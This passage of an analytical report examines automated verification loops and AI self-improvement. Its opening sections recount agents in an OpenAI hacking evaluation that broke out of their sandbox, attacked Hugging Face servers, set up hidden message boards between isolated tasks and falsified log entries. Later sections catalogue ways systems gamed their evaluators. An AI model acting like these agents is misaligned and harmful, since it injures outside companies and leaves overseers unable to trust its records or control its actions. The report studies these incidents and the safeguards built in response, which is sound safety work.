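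The evidence about motives is weaker. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels in detail. The AI agents that assigned the labels ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out part of what caused its behavior. Many agents had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help them.

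Training probably explains some of this behavior. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during the research model's training, where they were sometimes rewarded. Agents may therefore have tended to break into whatever was available, with or without a good reason. Many recognized that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent that refused called the activity malicious.

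The two reports also differ on whether the agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its evaluators and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in at least 96 of their transcripts (about 7%), and they believe an evaluator checking for cheating would have used these transcripts. The false entries were small, obvious tests, so they probably don't change the overall account. But investigators can't fully trust a record of an agent's actions if the agent can alter it.

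Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, a period the company set, and agreed with it on the questions they would examine. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. The handling of earlier warnings was outside their remit, so the account of those warnings comes mainly from OpenAI.

### Warnings before the breach

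OpenAI's telemetry had revealed much of the problem before the agents reached Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. The alert worked, and on 27 June responders identified the message board and the evaluation behind it, but staff underestimated what the alert meant.

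After the server crash, responders fixed the flaw that had given the agents administrator access, and rebuilding the server erased the old message board. The incident response leaders did not yet know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI restarted its evaluations the next day, and within two days agents had found a new way to communicate through the same kind of server.

OpenAI took more than eight days to notice the breach. Agents first extracted data from a Hugging Face server early on 11 July. The alert that led to their discovery came on 19 July and concerned a separate attack, on OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. They didn't connect the runs to Hugging Face until the next day, when they found the stolen credentials.

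Logs of network activity and logins can show unusual activity, but often not the reason for it. The agents' written reasoning was more revealing because they openly discussed cheating. OpenAI says that the system it now uses to monitor this reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying this incident, and its report does not give the system's false alarm rate. An alert would have helped only if someone had then stopped the evaluation.

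### Incidents at Anthropic and in OpenAI's training

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed similar incidents of its own. They resulted from misconfigured evaluations, whereas OpenAI's agents had exploited previously unknown flaws in the package server. A sandbox therefore has to withstand ordinary setup mistakes as well as sophisticated attacks.

In September, one of OpenAI's agents got around its internet restrictions during training and sent questions to a public chatbot. In response, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The agent seems to have done far less harm than those in July, but the incident showed that OpenAI's first round of repairs had left a gap.

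### New safeguards and safety cases

That first round had included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models that OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) cites as reasons both the breach and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have dangerous hacking abilities.

OpenAI isolated untrusted code more strictly and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It also extended monitoring to all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert is serious, staff have another 30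 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, the doubts of 27 June would have been a reason to stop.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a detailed, evidence-backed argument about the risks of an activity. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigation. The company describes full safety cases as a long-term goal and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as in those industries, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behavior.

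By October, OpenAI had rebuilt its training environment to work offline and had used its strongest models to attack it. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes the weaknesses this exposed, including escapes from virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. It also describes how OpenAI resumed frontier training with stronger defenses.

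Such tests are valuable when they find a flaw, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that the sandbox is secure. If 1,000 independent attempts to escape all fail, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. At that rate, 20,000 agents would produce about 60 escapes. The model in training may also become better at escaping than the models that tested its sandbox.

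OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. OpenAI's own safety group may examine these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees them. The document does not mention requiring approval from anyone outside the company. It concludes that developers should train frontier models without live internet access and should not rely on a sandbox alone.

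OpenAI has since proposed safety thresholds that would apply to every leading AI company, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not yet specify the threshold or what a company would have to show to pass.

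## Which tasks suit automated verification at machine speed

ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the Hugging Face breach, could immediately verify whether a flag was correct. It still led to the most serious incident among the nine cases, so a fast and exact check does not by itself make a loop safe to leave running.

| Case | What it scores | Time per evaluation | Main source of error | Known exploitation | Independent check | Possible harm during testing |
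|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Constructions, programs | Seconds to many hours | Conditions tested at too few points | Functions that misbehave between the points | Proofs, fresh workloads | Wasted computing |
| Lean and Dafny | Proofs | Usually seconds to minutes | Statements that omit part of the intent | Unproved assumptions, altered specifications | A person reads the statement | Almost none |
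| GPU kernels | Correctness, speed | A minute or more | Tests of the kernel on its own | Stored outputs, interference with the check | Training speed of a complete model | Crashes on the test machine |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding agents | Hours | Small samples of tasks | Removal of the markers for false claims | Other benchmarks | Damage by unread code |
| Qwen's coding models | Code repairs | Minutes | Tests that don't match the instructions | Copied fixes | Records of the agent's behavior | Misuse of network access |
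| Automated AI researchers | Trained models | Five minutes to days | Random variation, short runs | Repeated submissions | New seeds, unseen benchmarks | Mostly wasted computing |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | Papers, proofs, code | One model call or more | Labels that cover only earlier work | A prover that suited its own evaluator | Held-out human decisions, but none on new papers | Little |
| Coding assistants | Users' reactions | An hour to months | Faults that users miss | Clarifying questions in place of risky edits | Correctness tests before release | Lost data, insecure code |
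| ExploitGym | Captured flags | Instant check after a long run | Impossible tasks | Flags calculated without an attack | Transcripts, network logs | Attacks on outside companies |

In every case, it was possible to score well without doing the work as intended, and this was rarely visible in the loop's own score. The evidence usually came from another source, such as a theorem that capped the true value, a public leaderboard or a company's login records.

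Harm depends mainly on what a candidate can access while it runs, more than on how flawed the evaluator is. Sakana AI's evaluator for kernels was badly flawed, but the company lost little more than computing time and had to apologize.

The cases also differ in whether they score a piece of work or the system that produced it. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, point out that a passing test is evidence that the program works, not that the agent has improved. To show improvement, they want the updated agent compared with a frozen copy on held-out tasks under matched conditions. This is slower and noisier than a single test because it averages over many tasks. A loop that improves agents is therefore harder to run unattended than one that improves programs, even when both rely on the same test suites.

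### Wei's five conditions

Wei proposes a "verifier's law", by which AI is easier to train on a task the easier the task is to verify. He lists five conditions:

- **Objective truth:** everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- **Speed:** checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- **Scale:** many checks can run at once.
- **Low noise:** the result tracks the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
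- **Continuous reward:** the score can rank many solutions to one problem.

AlphaEvolve's hexagon problem meets all five, and Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

The cases support the general idea, though a few seconds is too strict a limit. AlphaEvolve can use evaluations that take hours, and autoresearch found real improvements with five-minute runs. A continuous reward helps but isn't essential. Models learned from proof checkers that only accept or reject, although they learned much more with partial credit. Wei notes that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples gives a continuous score. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this, but it requires more tests and introduces some random error.

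Low noise is harder to confirm than the other conditions, because developers can easily see that a benchmark is fast but need an expensive audit to learn how often it is wrong. Wei wrote that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years met the first four conditions, including low noise, and that a benchmark that didn't would struggle to become popular. But SWE-bench Verified became very popular, and OpenAI's audit later found faulty tests in it.

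None of the five conditions concerns safety. Karpathy's shorter list, which Willison (2025) quotes, requires an environment that is resettable, efficient enough for many attempts, and rewardable. By "resettable" Karpathy means only that a new attempt can start afresh, but a stricter reading, that the effects of an attempt can be undone, would be useful. A loop can discard a bad hexagon packing and lose nothing, but nobody can undo the attack on Hugging Face's servers or restore a customer's deleted database that has no backup.

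### Qwen's three qualities

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team judges evaluators by three qualities. Scalability means that the signal is cheap enough to produce in the quantities that training requires. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the signal reflects. Robustness is whether the evaluator's judgments hold up on varied and adversarial inputs, and keep holding up as the generator improves. The team argues that most evaluators have only two of the three:

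| Evaluator | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Yes | No | Relatively |
| Language models as judges | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human experts | No | Yes | Yes |

Robustness is a useful addition to Wei's list, but some of these ratings seem too high. The team's models exploited tests until the team added a monitor, and its first web page evaluator often disagreed with people about individual pages. The rating for human experts is the hardest to check because there is seldom a better judge to compare them with.

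The team says that no evaluator yet has all three qualities. This seems right for coding agents. In pure mathematics, Lean comes close when the theorem itself is the goal and its statement is short enough for a person to check.

### Three classes of task

A task suits an unattended loop if its check is sound and covers everything that matters about the answer, and if running a bad candidate can do no harm. If the evaluator can be wrong in ways that matter, the loop needs periodic checks by people or on held-out data, frequent enough to catch mistakes before later candidates build on them. A task is unsuitable at present if no trustworthy check is quick enough to use, or if testing a candidate exposes outsiders to serious harm.

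| Class | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Unattended loop | Packing shapes with an exact check of overlaps; proving a fixed statement in Lean; factoring large numbers; finding matrix-multiplication methods |
| Periodic human or held-out checks | Writing GPU kernels; repairing existing software; improving an agent's scaffold; tuning the training of small models; suggesting a programmer's next edit |
| Unsuitable at present | Writing research papers without expert readers; choosing which research problems matter; finding a diet that prolongs life; testing hacking skills with a route to the internet; practicing on customers' live databases |

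"Unattended" describes only the search. Someone still has to choose the problem, read the formal statement and isolate the machine.

Optimizing GPU kernels is a task that can almost run unattended. If the loop could prove that each new kernel computes the same function as the original, nobody would need to supervise correctness. Usefulness would still need supervision, because a kernel can run faster on its own without speeding up training. Training a complete model with the best kernels at the end of each day would catch this, using a small fraction of the compute needed to train one for every candidate.

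Mathematical problems written in ordinary language are also only partly suited to automated verification. A loop can search for a Lean proof overnight without supervision, but someone should first check that the Lean statement matches the original problem. Otherwise, the loop may prove an easier theorem.

The same kind of feedback can suit one task better than another, as with Cursor's Tab and Composer models. A programmer can quickly ignore a bad suggestion from Tab, whereas Composer edits files and runs commands, so a mistake can do damage before anyone reacts. User feedback with a staged release is probably enough for Tab, but Composer also needs tests of correctness and dangerous behavior before each release.

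Some unsuitable tasks could move up a class. A hacking test could join the other agent benchmarks, which need periodic checks, if it had no route out of its machine, no impossible tasks and someone ready to stop it. The diet task would be harder to move. A loop could score diets within weeks by their effect on blood tests, but researchers would still need years of data to establish how well those tests predict a longer life.

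### The arithmetic of speed

One machine running continuously can complete 8,640 ten-second tests a day, but only 288 five-minute tests. A hundred machines could complete 28,800 five-minute tests, but if each round of candidates builds on the results of the last, there is still time for only 288 rounds a day. If a test takes a week, there is time for only 52 rounds a year, however many machines are available. Extra hardware therefore helps a broad search more than a long chain of improvements.

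Suppose that generating a batch of candidates takes nine hours and evaluating it takes one. With a generator that is s times as fast, the cycle takes

9/s + 1 hours

| Generator speed | Cycle | Overall speedup | Share of cycle spent on evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10 hours | 1× | 10% |
| 10× | 1.9 hours | 5.3× | 53% |
| 100× | 1.09 hours | 9.2× | 92% |
| Unlimited | 1 hour | 10× | 100% |

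A faster generator can make this loop at most ten times as fast. Once the generator is 100 times as fast, speeding it up another tenfold would save about five minutes per cycle, while halving the evaluation time would save 30. The generator could start on new candidates during the evaluation, but without the latest results, and each evaluation would still take an hour.

People are much slower than either kind of machine test. A reviewer who spends half an hour on each change can check 16 in an eight-hour day. If a loop produces 100 changes a day, either 84 of them wait or the reviewer spends less time on each.

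### What happened to human review at one company

A software company ran into the limits of human review after June 2025, when its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then, total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests.

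| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| Automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

These percentages understate the growth in unreviewed code. Suppose the company had 100 pull requests a month at first and 310 later. The number with a written human comment would have risen from 39 to about 65, so reviewers examined more code in total. But the number that no person reviewed would have risen from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment.

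The company therefore merged more code even though human review capacity limited how closely people could examine it. It sent more changes through automated review instead of letting them pile up unreviewed. Managers who rely on human review as a safeguard should probably expect the same under pressure to deliver.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures are only partly reassuring because they miss security flaws, outages and code that will be hard to maintain, and people can reverse only the mistakes they notice. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes addressed old faults or new ones. The company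 was also unusually favorable to AI and did not limit its developers' use of the tools.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source AI projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active accounts may explain it. The human review rate for accounts the paper labels "fleet operators" fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers suggested that the growing volume of pull requests led them to use AI for reviews.

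### Will better AI remove the bottleneck?

Automated review eased the company's shortage of reviewers, and some researchers expect AI to do the same for AI research as a whole. Others expect slow experiments and unclear goals to hold it back. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, some observers see today's AI-assisted research as the early stages of Good's feedback loop, while others see it as ordinary tool use within work that people direct.

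Public evidence is too thin to settle the question. In the October 2026 RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues note that several leading laboratories say AI writes most of their new code. However, no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. The laboratories also don't systematically report how much computing AI-directed experiments use, or how much of their models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas.

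Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the feedback would have to be. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. In their model, this happens if

a × b × c > 1

where a is the growth in the efficiency of AI algorithms relative to the growth in research effort, b is how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and c is how strongly capability responds to more efficient algorithms. They take a to be about 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort seem to have tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and this makes c about 6.5. So b has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. In other words, each extra point on the index would have to make research at least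 15% more productive.

The actual figure seems to be lower. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive, which works out to about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, but also that the gain per point is rising.

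The comparison of 9% with 15% is sensitive to the assumed growth rates. If algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year instead of threefold, as one cited estimate has it, *a* would rise to ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, which is below the 9%. If research effort had instead grown fourfold a year, with algorithmic efficiency still tripling, the threshold would be about 19%. The calculation is more useful for identifying what laboratories should measure than for deciding whether self-sustaining acceleration has begun.

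Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up research more where verifying results takes few resources, as in making models run more efficiently, than where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. Progress could therefore surge briefly and then slow, because the steps that AI can't improve would come to make up most of the cost of training (Amdahl's law).

In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls the idea that AI will start generating better and better AI by itself "nonsense". He argues that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware, and "test it exhaustively in real world settings".

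Part of this objection is out of date, since AlphaEvolve has contributed to chip design and Anthropic's agents have found better ways to train small models. His point about testing is stronger, because a better generator can't make a security flaw surface sooner in ordinary use or shorten a month-long training run. But people don't test their models exhaustively before building the next one either. For progress to accelerate, AI only has to find improvements faster than people do, using tests good enough to tell most real gains from false ones.

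AI can also help build those tests. Language models already write test scripts and evaluator programs, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI could help design better training environments, which would also ease a shortage of good data. But developers have needed human labels or trusted evaluators to measure the accuracy of such evaluators. Better AI will therefore probably improve evaluators quickly where ground truth is easy to get, such as when running a program reveals the answer. It will help less where the truth takes years to emerge or people disagree about the goal.

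In a note published by METR (2026), Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the economics paper, say that the evidence for each proposed bottleneck, including data, computing and experiments, is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Anthropic similarly says that AI cannot yet design its own successor without people, and that reaching that point is not inevitable but could happen before most institutions are ready.

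Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration in the near term is more likely in narrow abilities than in broad ones. Software and mathematics might advance very quickly while fields that depend on messier evidence lag behind. A narrow acceleration could still spread to those fields. If an agent trying only to raise benchmark scores discovered how to make models learn from far fewer examples, those models would learn more from each slow real-world test, and the slowness would matter less.
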